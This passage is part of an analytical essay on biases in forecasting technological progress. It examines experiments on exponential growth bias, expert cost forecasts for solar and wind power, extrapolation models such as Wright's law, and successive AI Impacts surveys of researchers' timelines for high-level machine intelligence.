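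That doubt is often reasonable, because most firms cannot keep growing fast. Damping a trend is under-reaction only if the trend was going to continue. Analysts forecast 20% growth for growth firms, when 14% would have been about right.

### Judgments of rapidly improving AI

In September 2017, Meikle also asked 213 people when computers would first do various tasks, including four that Meikle considered already done. The median answer for each of those four was a future year. For example, people expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, although one had done so earlier in 2017. They expected computers to correctly identify types of cancer in 2030, although Meikle dates this achievement to 2016. Between 5% and 15% of respondents, depending on the task, said computers would never do it.

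These answers could come from exponential growth bias or from not following the news. People who had not heard about the poker match would give a late date even if they projected trends well. Some of the tasks are also open to interpretation, since a system might identify cancer in one study and still be unreliable in a hospital.

Meikle's next study went against the dissertation's hypothesis. If people underestimate exponential growth, and experts do so less, the public should expect human-level AI later than experts do, but they expected it earlier. Meikle asked 388 members of the public questions from two earlier expert surveys. The public's median date for an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 among the experts. Asked when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to convince a human judge that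 it is a person, the public said 2030 and the experts had said 2040.

This does not show that the public is free of the bias. The experts had answered years earlier, one group in 2009 and the other around 2013, so the public had seen several more years of progress. Meikle also lacked the experts' individual answers and could not test whether the differences were due to chance. But the result is a reason not to assume that a bias found in people's estimates of bank balances will make their forecasts of AI too late, since few people forecasting human-level AI start with a growth rate and compound it.

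The remaining experiments tested whether people resist unwelcome conclusions. In one, 802 people chose how intelligent computers were relative to either humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later and asked how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 4.29 for the human comparison and 4.54 for the chimpanzee comparison. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth rates of 50% or more, the gap was wider, with averages of 4.31 and 4.89.

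Another 639 people rated their agreement with predictions about progress by a given year, such as that computers would be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain predictions and 3.66 when they included a bad consequence, such as mass unemployment. Adding a good consequence made no difference, which makes it less likely that people were only objecting to longer, more specific claims. They may still have found the bad consequences less plausible than the good ones, which could be a judgment about the economy rather than wishful thinking.

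In the last experiment, with 909 people, agreement was 4.09 for good consequences and 3.48 for bad ones. Meikle expected fast growth to widen this gap, but found no significant evidence that it did. The experiments suggest that people may partly discount evidence of fast progress if they dislike its consequences, but the effects are small. The experiments also measured agreement with statements, which may not carry over to the dates people forecast.

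### Why people can over-react and under-project

Staying too close to the latest value could explain both why people over-react in Landier's experiment and why they project too little growth in Meikle's bank task. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 20, the right forecast is 12, but participants tended to forecast a value nearer to 20, which was too high. If a bank balance of $20 grows by 50% a year, it will reach about $152 in five years, but most people would probably guess something much nearer to $20, which is too low.

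This explanation depends on which number people start from. Investors seem to start from the latest return, so if that return is high and their forecasts stay close to it, they expect prices to keep climbing. If they started from the latest price instead, they would expect much less growth.

Forecasters of technological progress can look at either the level of a technology or its rate of improvement. The level can grow as steeply as one of Meikle's bank balances. Meikle cites figures showing that one dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002, which is growth of about 60% a year. The rate of improvement goes up and down from year to year, more like the series in Landier's experiment. Forecasters are therefore likely to project too little growth if they look at the level, and too much if they look at the rate after a fast year.

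A forecaster can over-react to recent performance and underestimate compounding at the same time. Suppose a technology normally doubles every year, and then doubles twice in one year. If the right response is to expect 1.27 doublings a year, the technology will improve about 6,700-fold over the next decade. A forecaster who over-reacts and expects 1.6 doublings a year should predict a 66,000-fold improvement, but if they guess the total without calculating, they might say a few hundred, which is far too low despite the over-reaction. Over one year, compounding hardly matters, so the same forecaster would predict too much improvement. After a good year, forecasts for the next year or two may therefore be too optimistic while forecasts for the distant future are too cautious.

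Neither study is a perfect comparison for technology. In Landier's experiment, μ and ρ never changed, so no single round could be evidence that the series had permanently sped up, whereas a fast year for a technology can be. Meikle's bank guaranteed its growth rate for 40 years. Technological progress resembles the bank balance only while its trend lasts, and the trend may end if the technology runs into physical limits or loses its funding.

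### From investors and students to technical experts

In one version of Landier's experiment, the participants were MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science, some of whom were told the exact form of the rule that produced the numbers. Their biases were about the same as those of the general public. But participants in these experiments spent only about ten seconds on each round and saw only the numbers. An AI researcher can take longer and may know why a model improved, for example because a laboratory spent ten times as much on training it. Knowing the cause helps in judging whether the improvement will last.

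Experience with the subject may help more than mathematical training. Da and colleagues report that professionals on Forcerank relied less on past returns than other participants did and looked further back. Past returns also explained less of the variation in financial officers' expectations than in those of Gallup's investors. Neither comparison randomly assigned people to these jobs, so the differences could reflect the kind of people who choose them. Professional experience also did not prevent analysts from overestimating growth firms.

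AI researchers also get much less feedback than any of these groups, because nobody has yet seen the outcome of a forecast of HLMI. Forcerank's participants could usually see how their rankings had turned out within a week. Landier's participants saw a result after every forecast but hardly improved.

Exponential growth bias is probably the least likely to carry over to experts, because they need not do the arithmetic in their heads. Meikle recounts that in 1990 biochemists planned to decode the human genome within 15 years, although they had decoded only about one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace the work would have taken thousands of years, but they expected computing to keep improving exponentially, and they finished in 13 years. Meikle chose this case to illustrate exponential growth, so it shows that experts can plan around a steep trend, but not how often they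 do.

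## Past forecasts of solar power, wind power and other measured technologies

Records of solar panel prices go back to the 1950s, and researchers have repeatedly asked experts how far the costs of solar and wind power would fall. The target dates of some of those forecasts have now passed, so one can compare the forecasts with the actual costs and with simple extrapolations from earlier costs.

Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, asked 18 specialists about the future price of solar panels per peak watt, which is the price of enough panel to generate one watt in full sunlight. The specialists disagreed a lot, but overall they thought it very likely that some type of panel would reach $1.20 per peak watt by 2030. Only seven gave better than even odds of reaching $0.30 by then.

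*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a module price of $0.82 in 2013. So a price that the specialists had thought very likely within 22 years arrived within five. They weren't necessarily wrong, because something very likely to happen by 2030 may well happen much sooner. Showing that they expected too little progress would require knowing what chance they gave to such a low price by 2013.

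### Two surveys of wind experts

The evidence on wind power is better because researchers asked similar experts similar questions before and after a surprise. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compares surveys from 2015 and 2020. Both asked about the levelized cost of wind power, the price per unit of electricity that a project needs to cover its building, financing and running costs.

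From 2014 to 2019 the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the data source, and the cost of offshore wind by 28% to 49%. The 2015 survey had asked 163 experts for a low-cost scenario, with only a 10% chance that costs would be even lower. Costs fell faster than the great majority of the experts had predicted even in that scenario. A single miss like this could be bad luck, because outcomes with a 10% chance do happen and the experts were all forecasting the same costs, so their forecasts were not independent.

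Wiser and colleagues had told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and in the price of materials such as steel, both of which fell. For onshore wind, those falls explain only a small part of the gap, perhaps 5% of the cost. Turbines also grew faster than the experts expected, and they may have underestimated how much auctions would push developers to cut costs.

Extrapolating past costs would not have improved the experts' forecasts for wind power. Historically, the cost of onshore wind had fallen by 10% to 20% each time the world's total installed capacity doubled, and the median forecast in 2015 was consistent with that record. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolating would probably have meant forecasting further rises. The experts correctly predicted that offshore costs would start to fall,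 but not how fast.

In 2020, after five years of unexpectedly fast progress, the experts expected costs in 2050 to be 43% lower than the 2015 forecast for onshore wind, 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, and 45% lower for floating ones. These revisions came mostly from the lower starting point. For example, if a cost starts at 100 and experts expect it to fall by 40%, they forecast 60. If it soon drops to 65 and they again expect a fall of 40%, their new forecast is 39. That is 35% below the old one, although they expect the same proportional progress.

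| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in cost by 2050 | 35% to 41% | 37% to 49% |
| Starting year | 2014 | 2019 |
| Starting cost | A suggested figure, which experts could change | Each expert's own estimate |
| Other forecast years | 2020 and 2030 | 2025 and 2035 |
| Respondents | 163 | 140 |
| Response rate | 34% | 22% |
| "Leading experts" among respondents | 22 | 55 |

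The second forecast covered five fewer years, so the expected pace rose slightly. For onshore wind, the experts in 2020 expected costs to fall by about 1.5% a year until 2050, at most 0.3 percentage points faster than in 2015. Costs had just been falling by 6% to 9% a year. In the learning rule described earlier, this corresponds to a K below 0.1. The experts almost completely accepted the new level of costs but expected progress to return to roughly its old rate. Their forecasts up to 2035 also implied that costs would fall by about 13% per doubling of capacity, back within the long-run range.

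Their forecasts of turbine size followed recent performance more closely. In 2015 the median expert expected European offshore turbines to grow from 3.4 megawatts to 11 by 2030, or about 0.5 megawatts a year. The turbines actually grew by about 0.7 megawatts a year, reaching 7 megawatts in 2019. The 2020 survey's forecast for offshore turbines was 17 megawatts by 2035, or about 0.6 a year. One possible reason is that manufacturers design turbines years before installing them, so experts can know some future sizes in advance.

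Wiser and colleagues built the 2020 sample from the 2015 list, removing people who had retired or left the industry and adding many new names. They also picked out a group of "leading experts" they considered especially well qualified. In 2015 this group had expected larger cost reductions than the other experts, and its share of respondents rose from 13% in 2015 to 39% in 2020. That could have lowered the average cost forecast without anyone changing their mind. But it probably had little effect, because in 2020 the leading experts were only slightly more optimistic than the full sample, and the difference was not statistically significant.

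The change in how experts gave their starting cost may matter more. In 2015, most respondents accepted the suggested figure. If that figure was too high, part of the later revision corrected it rather than reflecting new evidence. However, independent cost records also show the steep fall, so the change in the question is unlikely to explain most of the revision.

### Testing extrapolation on past data

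Judging whether the wind experts changed their forecasts enough requires knowing how well extrapolation usually works. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available by some past year and comparing it with what happened.

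The best forecasts came from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially, so each doubling took about the same time. But if solar panel production suddenly grew faster, only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost.

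Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to all the past data and assumed that costs would return to it. Solar costs had recently risen above the line because materials had become more expensive, so they forecast a sharp drop the next year. A forecaster who uses this method treats a recent surprise as temporary.

Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

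The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. Small changes in the logarithm are close to percentage changes, so a fall of 0.10 means that cost falls by about 10%. The shock is random and permanently changes the level of costs. If solar panels become unexpectedly cheap this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the lower price. Farmer and Lafond found that this method was more accurate on average than a trend line, especially over short periods, so forecasters have reason to pay attention to the latest level.

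### How forecast errors grow

The random walk also implies how large the errors should be. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes that go into the estimate of the drift, and h the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent of one another, the variance of the error in the log cost is:

s² × (h + h²/m)

The first term, h, comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second, h²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, which a longer record reduces. If the estimate is wrong by one percentage point a year, the forecast will be wrong by about twenty points after twenty years, so this term grows faster than the first. Farmer and Lafond also multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) when they estimate s from the same data, which matters mainly for short records.

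They tested the formula on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of costs. The errors grew with h at about the predicted rate, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks tend to carry over into the following year. Let θ be the share of a new shock that repeats the next year. The variance becomes:

s²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ]

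A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well, but Farmer and Lafond got only 0.25 when they estimated θ directly from the cost records, so its true value is uncertain. Some of the carry-over may come from using yearly averages, since a mid-year price drop lowers the averages for both that year and the next.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes and estimated a drift of −0.10 and an s of 0.15. The middle forecast for 2030 starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 and is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15. With θ at 0.63, the formula gives a variance of about 1.07 and a standard deviation of about 1.03. Moving two standard deviations in either direction multiplies or divides the price by almost eight. The table also applies the formula to two earlier years.

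| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

A technology whose price has fallen by 10% a year for three decades still has about a one-in-four chance of not getting cheaper next year. A single flat or very good year is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed.

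The same formula puts the chance of a price below $0.30 in 2030 at about 75%. Most of the 18 specialists in 2008 put it at 50% or lower, though Farmer and Lafond consider the two sets of predictions broadly comparable. Farmer and Lafond's estimate also used five more years of price data than the specialists had.

### How much weight the latest year deserves

Farmer and Lafond also tested how much of the record to use, and found that forecasts improved as they used more years, up to the 16 yearly changes that they tested in detail. The improvement was about as much as one would expect if rates of progress were constant. If rates changed often, old data should be misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years should do best. The result suggests that forecasters should average all the years they have, so K in the learning rule should be small for a technology with a long record.

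Suppose that solar prices usually fall by 0.10 a year on the log scale, but after 33 years of data they fall by 0.25 in a single year. Averaged over 34 years, the extra 0.15 raises the estimated rate of decline by only about 0.004, from 0.10 to 0.104 a year. The log price forecast for 17 years later falls by 0.15 because the starting price is lower and by another 0.075 because the estimated decline is faster, so most of the revision comes from the starting price. If shocks carry over into the following year, forecasters should also expect an unusually large decline that year, but not in later years.

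Much like this benchmark, the wind experts of 2020 started from the new costs and hardly changed the expected rate of change, so it is hard to say they under-reacted by its standard. But the benchmark might not suit wind power. Auctions and larger factories could have made costs fall faster for many years, and a forecaster who gives all past years equal weight would be slow to recognise this. Many of the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used cover only 10 to 20 years, which is a short time for detecting lasting changes of pace.

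The method also requires a quantity with a long record, such as the price per watt. Respondents to surveys about HLMI estimate the date of an event, and nobody knows where that event lies on any measured scale. AI researchers therefore cannot use the formula to work out how many years to shift their forecasts.

### Whether the famous misses are typical

People who write about forecasting often mention solar power because its success was surprising. Forecasts of technologies that disappointed, or that improved about as expected, get less attention. To find out whether experts usually underestimate progress, researchers have to choose technologies without regard to how the forecasts turned out.

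Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. They also made forecasts from past data using Wright's and Moore's laws. Overall, the laws' middle forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the laws' ranges contained the actual costs much more often.

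But both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, since the same support for clean energy could have made all the cost forecasts too high. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, co-author Laura Diaz Anadon similarly warns that the technologies are correlated and that the analysis covers one particular period.

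Extrapolation was too cautious for energy technologies up to 2019, but not for technologies in general. Across the larger set of technologies, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for extrapolation to be too optimistic or too pessimistic up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, for which they had less data, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Even this set leaves out some disappointments. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil, refined sugar and gas-fired power. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone who had extrapolated early progress in all 66 might have been disappointed more often. Farmer and Lafond report that their main results did not depend much on which data they included, but we can't infer from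 that how often a promising young technology stops improving.

Nuclear power was among the 13. In the United States, the cost of its electricity doubled or tripled over the period they studied, and for several decades forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. These forecasters expected more progress than the record showed, the opposite of the wind experts' mistake. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend. Solar costs also rose before 2009, and solar prices rose slightly in early 2021. Quartz attributes the 2021 rise to the soaring cost of polysilicon, a key material.

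Experts have therefore mostly underestimated recent progress in solar and wind power, but this does not show that they do so for every technology. Their more general problem seems to be that their ranges are too narrow. For ten energy technologies, Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 costs were generally narrower than the models' ranges. Among the wind experts surveyed in 2015, the more accurate ones tended to be more optimistic and less certain, with a wider gap between their middle and low-cost estimates.

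### Why experts hold back, and two ways to help them

Experts may see a steep trend and still hesitate to project it. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast that a cost will drop by 80% in ten years, even though solar costs have done so. That risk would be a reputational reason for the trend damping that psychologists find in experiments, and it could persist after the evidence is well known. *Clean technology cost projections*, a paper that compiles cost estimates for energy models, reports that recent studies still find many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

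Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose combining, over several rounds, the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. An engineer might know how to make a cheaper solar cell but not know that a government is about to subsidise millions of them. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Wider ranges should reduce overconfidence, but the briefings did not necessarily make the middle forecasts more accurate.

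*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, instead of asking for costs. They then used the past record of technologies with similar features to estimate how fast costs would fall. When they checked the method against the history of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

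## Repeated surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

The longest record of AI researchers' expectations comes from surveys asking them to predict dates, because AI has no measure equivalent to a solar panel's price per watt. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 email addresses, according to Portfolio (2026). About 10% of those invited replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

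The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 80.

### From individual answers to one date

Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs. It gives the probability that HLMI arrives around t years after the survey:

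f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

The number θ stretches or compresses the curve in time, k sets its shape, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If k is 1, HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, like the breakthrough with a 2% yearly chance in the earlier example. A larger k concentrates the probability around one period.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. It also always approaches 100% over time, so someone who doubts HLMI will ever arrive looks like someone who expects it very late. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment calls.

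Grace and colleagues combine the forecasts by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result can be far from the average of the individual dates. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance within 10 years and another gives it a 50% chance within 100, both with a k of 1. The average probability reaches 50% after 26 years, although the average of their two dates is 55 years. If the first researcher changes from 10 years to 5, the combined forecast falls to 16 years. If the second changes from 100 years to 50 instead, it falls only to 20.

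In this example, a five-year change by the optimist matters more than a fifty-year change by the sceptic. The published date can therefore move 13 years earlier even if most researchers moved their own dates by less.

### The four dates

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Distance in years | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 1 year earlier |
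| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 13 years earlier |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

The respondent numbers cover the whole survey, but only some respondents got the HLMI question, 1,714 of them in 2023.

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, the figure that Grace (2022) first reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* Grace and her colleagues later improved the data cleaning and changed some of the code, which moved the result to 2060, according to a footnote in the preprint of their paper on the 2023 survey. The table uses the corrected date. With 2059, the first two changes would be two years and twelve years, and the overall pattern would be the same.

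The 13-year change is too large to be explained by chance differences in who replied. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who had named years for given probabilities, using a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. The test doesn't explain why the two groups held different views. Individuals disagreed widely in both years, and the estimate of the average was more precise in 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

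AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date therefore does not reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

### What AI did between the surveys

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, despite notable advances in AI during that time. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could write fluent text from a short instruction, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods.

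The date then moved by thirteen years in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months". The preprint lists ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing AI Chat and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude as releases from that period. The date moved by five years in the fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

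A forecast date should stay the same when progress goes as expected. The 2016 respondents put HLMI 45 years away, so if the next six years had gone exactly as they expected, researchers in 2022 would have put it 39 years away. They put it 38 years away, so the nearly unchanged date does not show that researchers ignored progress for six years and then suddenly noticed it.

ChatGPT is also an imperfect example of new performance, because OpenAI built it on a language model that had finished training in early 2022, before that year's survey began. Its launch showed many people what such models could already do. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a clearer improvement in ability. The October 2023 survey came after both releases, so it cannot separate their effects.

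### What extrapolation would have predicted

The learning rule described earlier can give a rough estimate of the pace of progress implied by these revisions. Suppose researchers in 2022 expected steady progress and thought HLMI was 38 years of work away at that pace. They then saw fourteen months of faster progress, subtracted it from the remaining work, and raised their estimate of the pace by a fraction K of the surprise. The table shows how fast progress in each period would have to be, as a multiple of the pace expected in 2022, to produce the dates researchers gave. It treats each fourteen-month period as a single update.

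| Share of the surprise accepted as lasting (K) | Pace needed, 2022 to 2023 | Pace needed, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.27 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

If researchers updated their view of AI's current level but not of its pace, they must have seen about 14 years of expected progress in 14 months. That seems implausible, so the new level alone is a poor explanation for the change in 2023. If they assumed that about a quarter of the surprise speed-up would last, progress at two to three times the expected pace would be enough to explain the change.

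With a K of 0.27, the two revisions imply almost the same pace of progress in both periods, even though the first was thirteen years and the second five. The second is smaller because researchers had already raised their expectations and because HLMI was nearer, leaving fewer years to remove, so the drop need not mean that AI slowed down or that the excitement wore off. With a lower K, the same dates imply that progress slowed, and with a K of 1 they imply that it sped up again. The HLMI dates alone therefore can't show whether researchers extrapolated too strongly, because nobody has an independent measure of how much of the progress needed for HLMI happened in those fourteen months.

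Extra progress alone would bring every forecast date forward by about the same number of years, whereas a faster expected pace would bring distant dates forward by more. Between 2022 and 2023, the year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved forward by two years, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date moved forward by thirteen. The proportional changes were similar, however. The time remaining until the 10% date fell from seven years to four, or by 43%, and the time until the 50% date fell by 37%. This fits a change in the expected pace better than a one-off jump, although rounding to whole years affects the percentages a lot when the periods are this short.

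### Forecasts of nearer tasks

ESPAI respondents also forecast when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay or building a payment website. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to get AI to do it and succeed within a year. Each respondent makes forecasts for four tasks, which gave about 250 forecasts for each of the 39 tasks in 2023. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

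Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers predicted earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11. The dates moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. That spread would normally give a standard error of about 0.35 years, twice the 0.18 that Grace and colleagues report, but an average shift of zero is unlikely with either figure. The 21 to 11 split is weaker evidence of a shift, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine if each task were equally likely to move either way.

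A single belief that AI was progressing about 1.6 times as fast could explain why the average task moved earlier by only one year while HLMI moved by thirteen, as well as some of the shifts to later dates. Suppose the expected time to every milestone had shrunk by 37%, as it did for HLMI. A task six years away in 2022 would have been 3.8 years away fourteen months later, so its date would have moved earlier by only one year. A task ten years away would have moved earlier by two and a half years. A task two years away would have moved about half a year later, because its expected time would have shrunk by only about nine months while fourteen months passed.

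The same account fits the longer comparison poorly. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and only 3 had earlier ones. Taken at face value, these dates suggest that researchers had found progress slower than the 2016 group expected. Someone simply extrapolating from that would have moved the HLMI date later too, and by more than the task dates because HLMI was further away. Instead, the HLMI date was one year earlier than in the 2016 survey by 2022, and fourteen years earlier by 2023.

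The format of the task questions may partly explain the later dates. Respondents estimate how long it will be until a task is feasible, so nobody answering in 2023 could give a date before 2023. Any task that the 2016 group expected by 2020 would have to move later, even if AI had achieved it on time. Grace and colleagues kept the tasks from 2016 whether or not they thought AI had already done them. For example, one task concerns the World Series of Poker, and a computer had beaten a professional poker player by 2017. So the 15 later dates reflect both slower progress than expected and successes that respondents had missed or did not accept. The tasks that the 2016 group placed well beyond 2023 would make a fairer comparison.

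Researchers' forecasts for whole occupations have less of this problem, because researchers expected those occupations to take longer to automate. Between 2016 and the two later surveys, the forecast dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers were responding to slower progress in driverless vehicles than developers had promised, and to language models becoming able to write code. A general rise in optimism would have moved all four dates in the same direction. Four occupations are suggestive evidence at best, but this is some of the better evidence in the surveys that researchers respond to progress in particular fields.

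The task forecasts also suggest that researchers do not forecast HLMI by considering the tasks it would involve. In 2023 they expected machines to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics in 27 years, but expected HLMI in only 24. Few human mathematicians have solved such problems, so HLMI might not require a machine to do so. But someone who listed difficult tasks and estimated when machines could do the last of them would probably not have given HLMI the earlier date.

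### Researchers' own sense of progress

In ESPAI, researchers compare the rate of progress in the first and second halves of their time in their area. If faster progress led to earlier forecast dates, one might expect them to report faster progress in the second half.

| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half | Distance to HLMI in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 45 |
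| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 38 |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 24 |

The 2016 figures come from a later paper by Grace and colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives 65% and 11%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The respondents in 2023 had typically worked in their area for only five years, according to the preprint. The second half of that time ran from about spring 2021 to October 2023, so the question should have picked up much of the effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Yet the share who saw acceleration rose by only four percentage points from 2022. That rise would be about twice the standard error if every respondent had answered the question in both years, and less if only some did.

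The question records the direction of a change but not its size. A researcher would give the same answer in both years if they thought in 2022 that progress had become slightly faster and in 2023 that it had become three times as fast. The share also started above half, which limited how far it could rise. The small increase is therefore weak evidence that researchers saw no further acceleration, though it does not suggest that they did.

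Comparing averages from different years is a poor substitute for comparing individuals. If perceived progress drives forecasts, researchers who reported acceleration should have given earlier HLMI dates than others in the same survey. AI Impacts released open-source code with a reanalysis of the 2023 survey in December 2024, which makes this comparison easier to run. This pattern would be hard to interpret, because someone who is generally optimistic about AI might both remember its progress as accelerating and expect HLMI early. Finding no relationship would be more informative, because it would count against the idea that researchers extrapolate from the progress they have seen.

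The survey comes closest to measuring extrapolation with the projections described earlier. If f is the share of the way to human-level performance that an area has covered since the respondent joined it, the projection is:

years left = years worked in the area × (1 − f)/f

For a researcher with five years of experience, an f of 10% implies another 45 years to human performance, 20% implies 20, and 30% implies about 12. The 2023 survey's median projection of 19 years therefore depends on a fraction that researchers can barely estimate, since few could say with confidence whether their field has come a tenth or a fifth of the way.

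The closeness of the median projection, 19 years, to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who took the projections literally would expect HLMI only once the slowest area was solved, which could be far more than five years after the median one. The HLMI answers fit better with researchers who expect progress to accelerate or one general system to solve many areas at once. Otherwise, the two figures may be close by coincidence. A stronger test would be whether the projections shrank along with the HLMI forecasts from one survey to the next.

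### Whether HLMI stays a fixed distance away

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. But forecasting a constant number of years ahead cannot explain the survey results for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because the predicted dates would then have moved later by the time between surveys, which was six years, then one, then one.

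The idea that forecast dates stay a constant distance ahead also fails for the nearer tasks between 2022 and 2023. Their dates would have moved about a year later on average, but they moved a year earlier. The idea fits the change between 2016 and the later surveys better, since 15 of 18 tasks moved later. The data for those years are consistent with researchers keeping some near-term tasks a few years ahead while holding the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) roughly fixed.

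The HLMI date may have stayed the same in 2022 because some researchers remembered that their colleagues had expected HLMI around 2060 and repeated that date without considering whether progress had kept up. The 2016 survey was widely discussed, and AI Impacts says it was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017. In the table, these answers would look the same as careful judgments that AI was on schedule. However, this would not explain why the date changed in 2023, when respondents could have repeated it again.

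ESPAI's published date can also hide the habit that Armstrong and Sotala describe, because it comes from an average curve, whereas they counted individual predictions. If half of the respondents always said 20 years and the other half gave much later dates that got earlier with each survey, the combined estimate of years remaining would fall even though half of the sample never changed their answer. Checking for this would require the spread of individual answers in each survey, especially to see whether the share near 20 years stayed the same.

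The next survey would help show whether the distance to the forecast date has stopped shrinking now that it is within the popular range, or whether researchers are still learning. If AI Impacts repeated the survey at the end of 2026 and the distance had settled at 18 years, the forecast date would be 2044. If researchers had instead kept adjusting their forecasts by about a quarter of each surprise, and progress had continued at the pace implied by the last two surveys, the date would be about 2038.

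### What three changes can show about cause

Four surveys give only three changes in forecasts, which many explanations could fit. Even if the three periods ranked in the same order by speed of AI progress and by size of yearly revision, the match could be due to chance. Three periods can be ranked in only six ways, so an unrelated series would match one time in six. In practice, a chance match is more likely than that, because anyone choosing a measure of AI progress today already knows which period had the largest revision.

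Between August 2022 and October 2023, researchers' forecast dates moved earlier by much more than chance or the passage of time can explain. Something in that period changed researchers' minds or changed who replied. AI's performance is an obvious candidate, but the survey can't separate its effect from that of the press coverage, public warnings and investment that came with the new products, because it has no group of researchers who saw the products without them.

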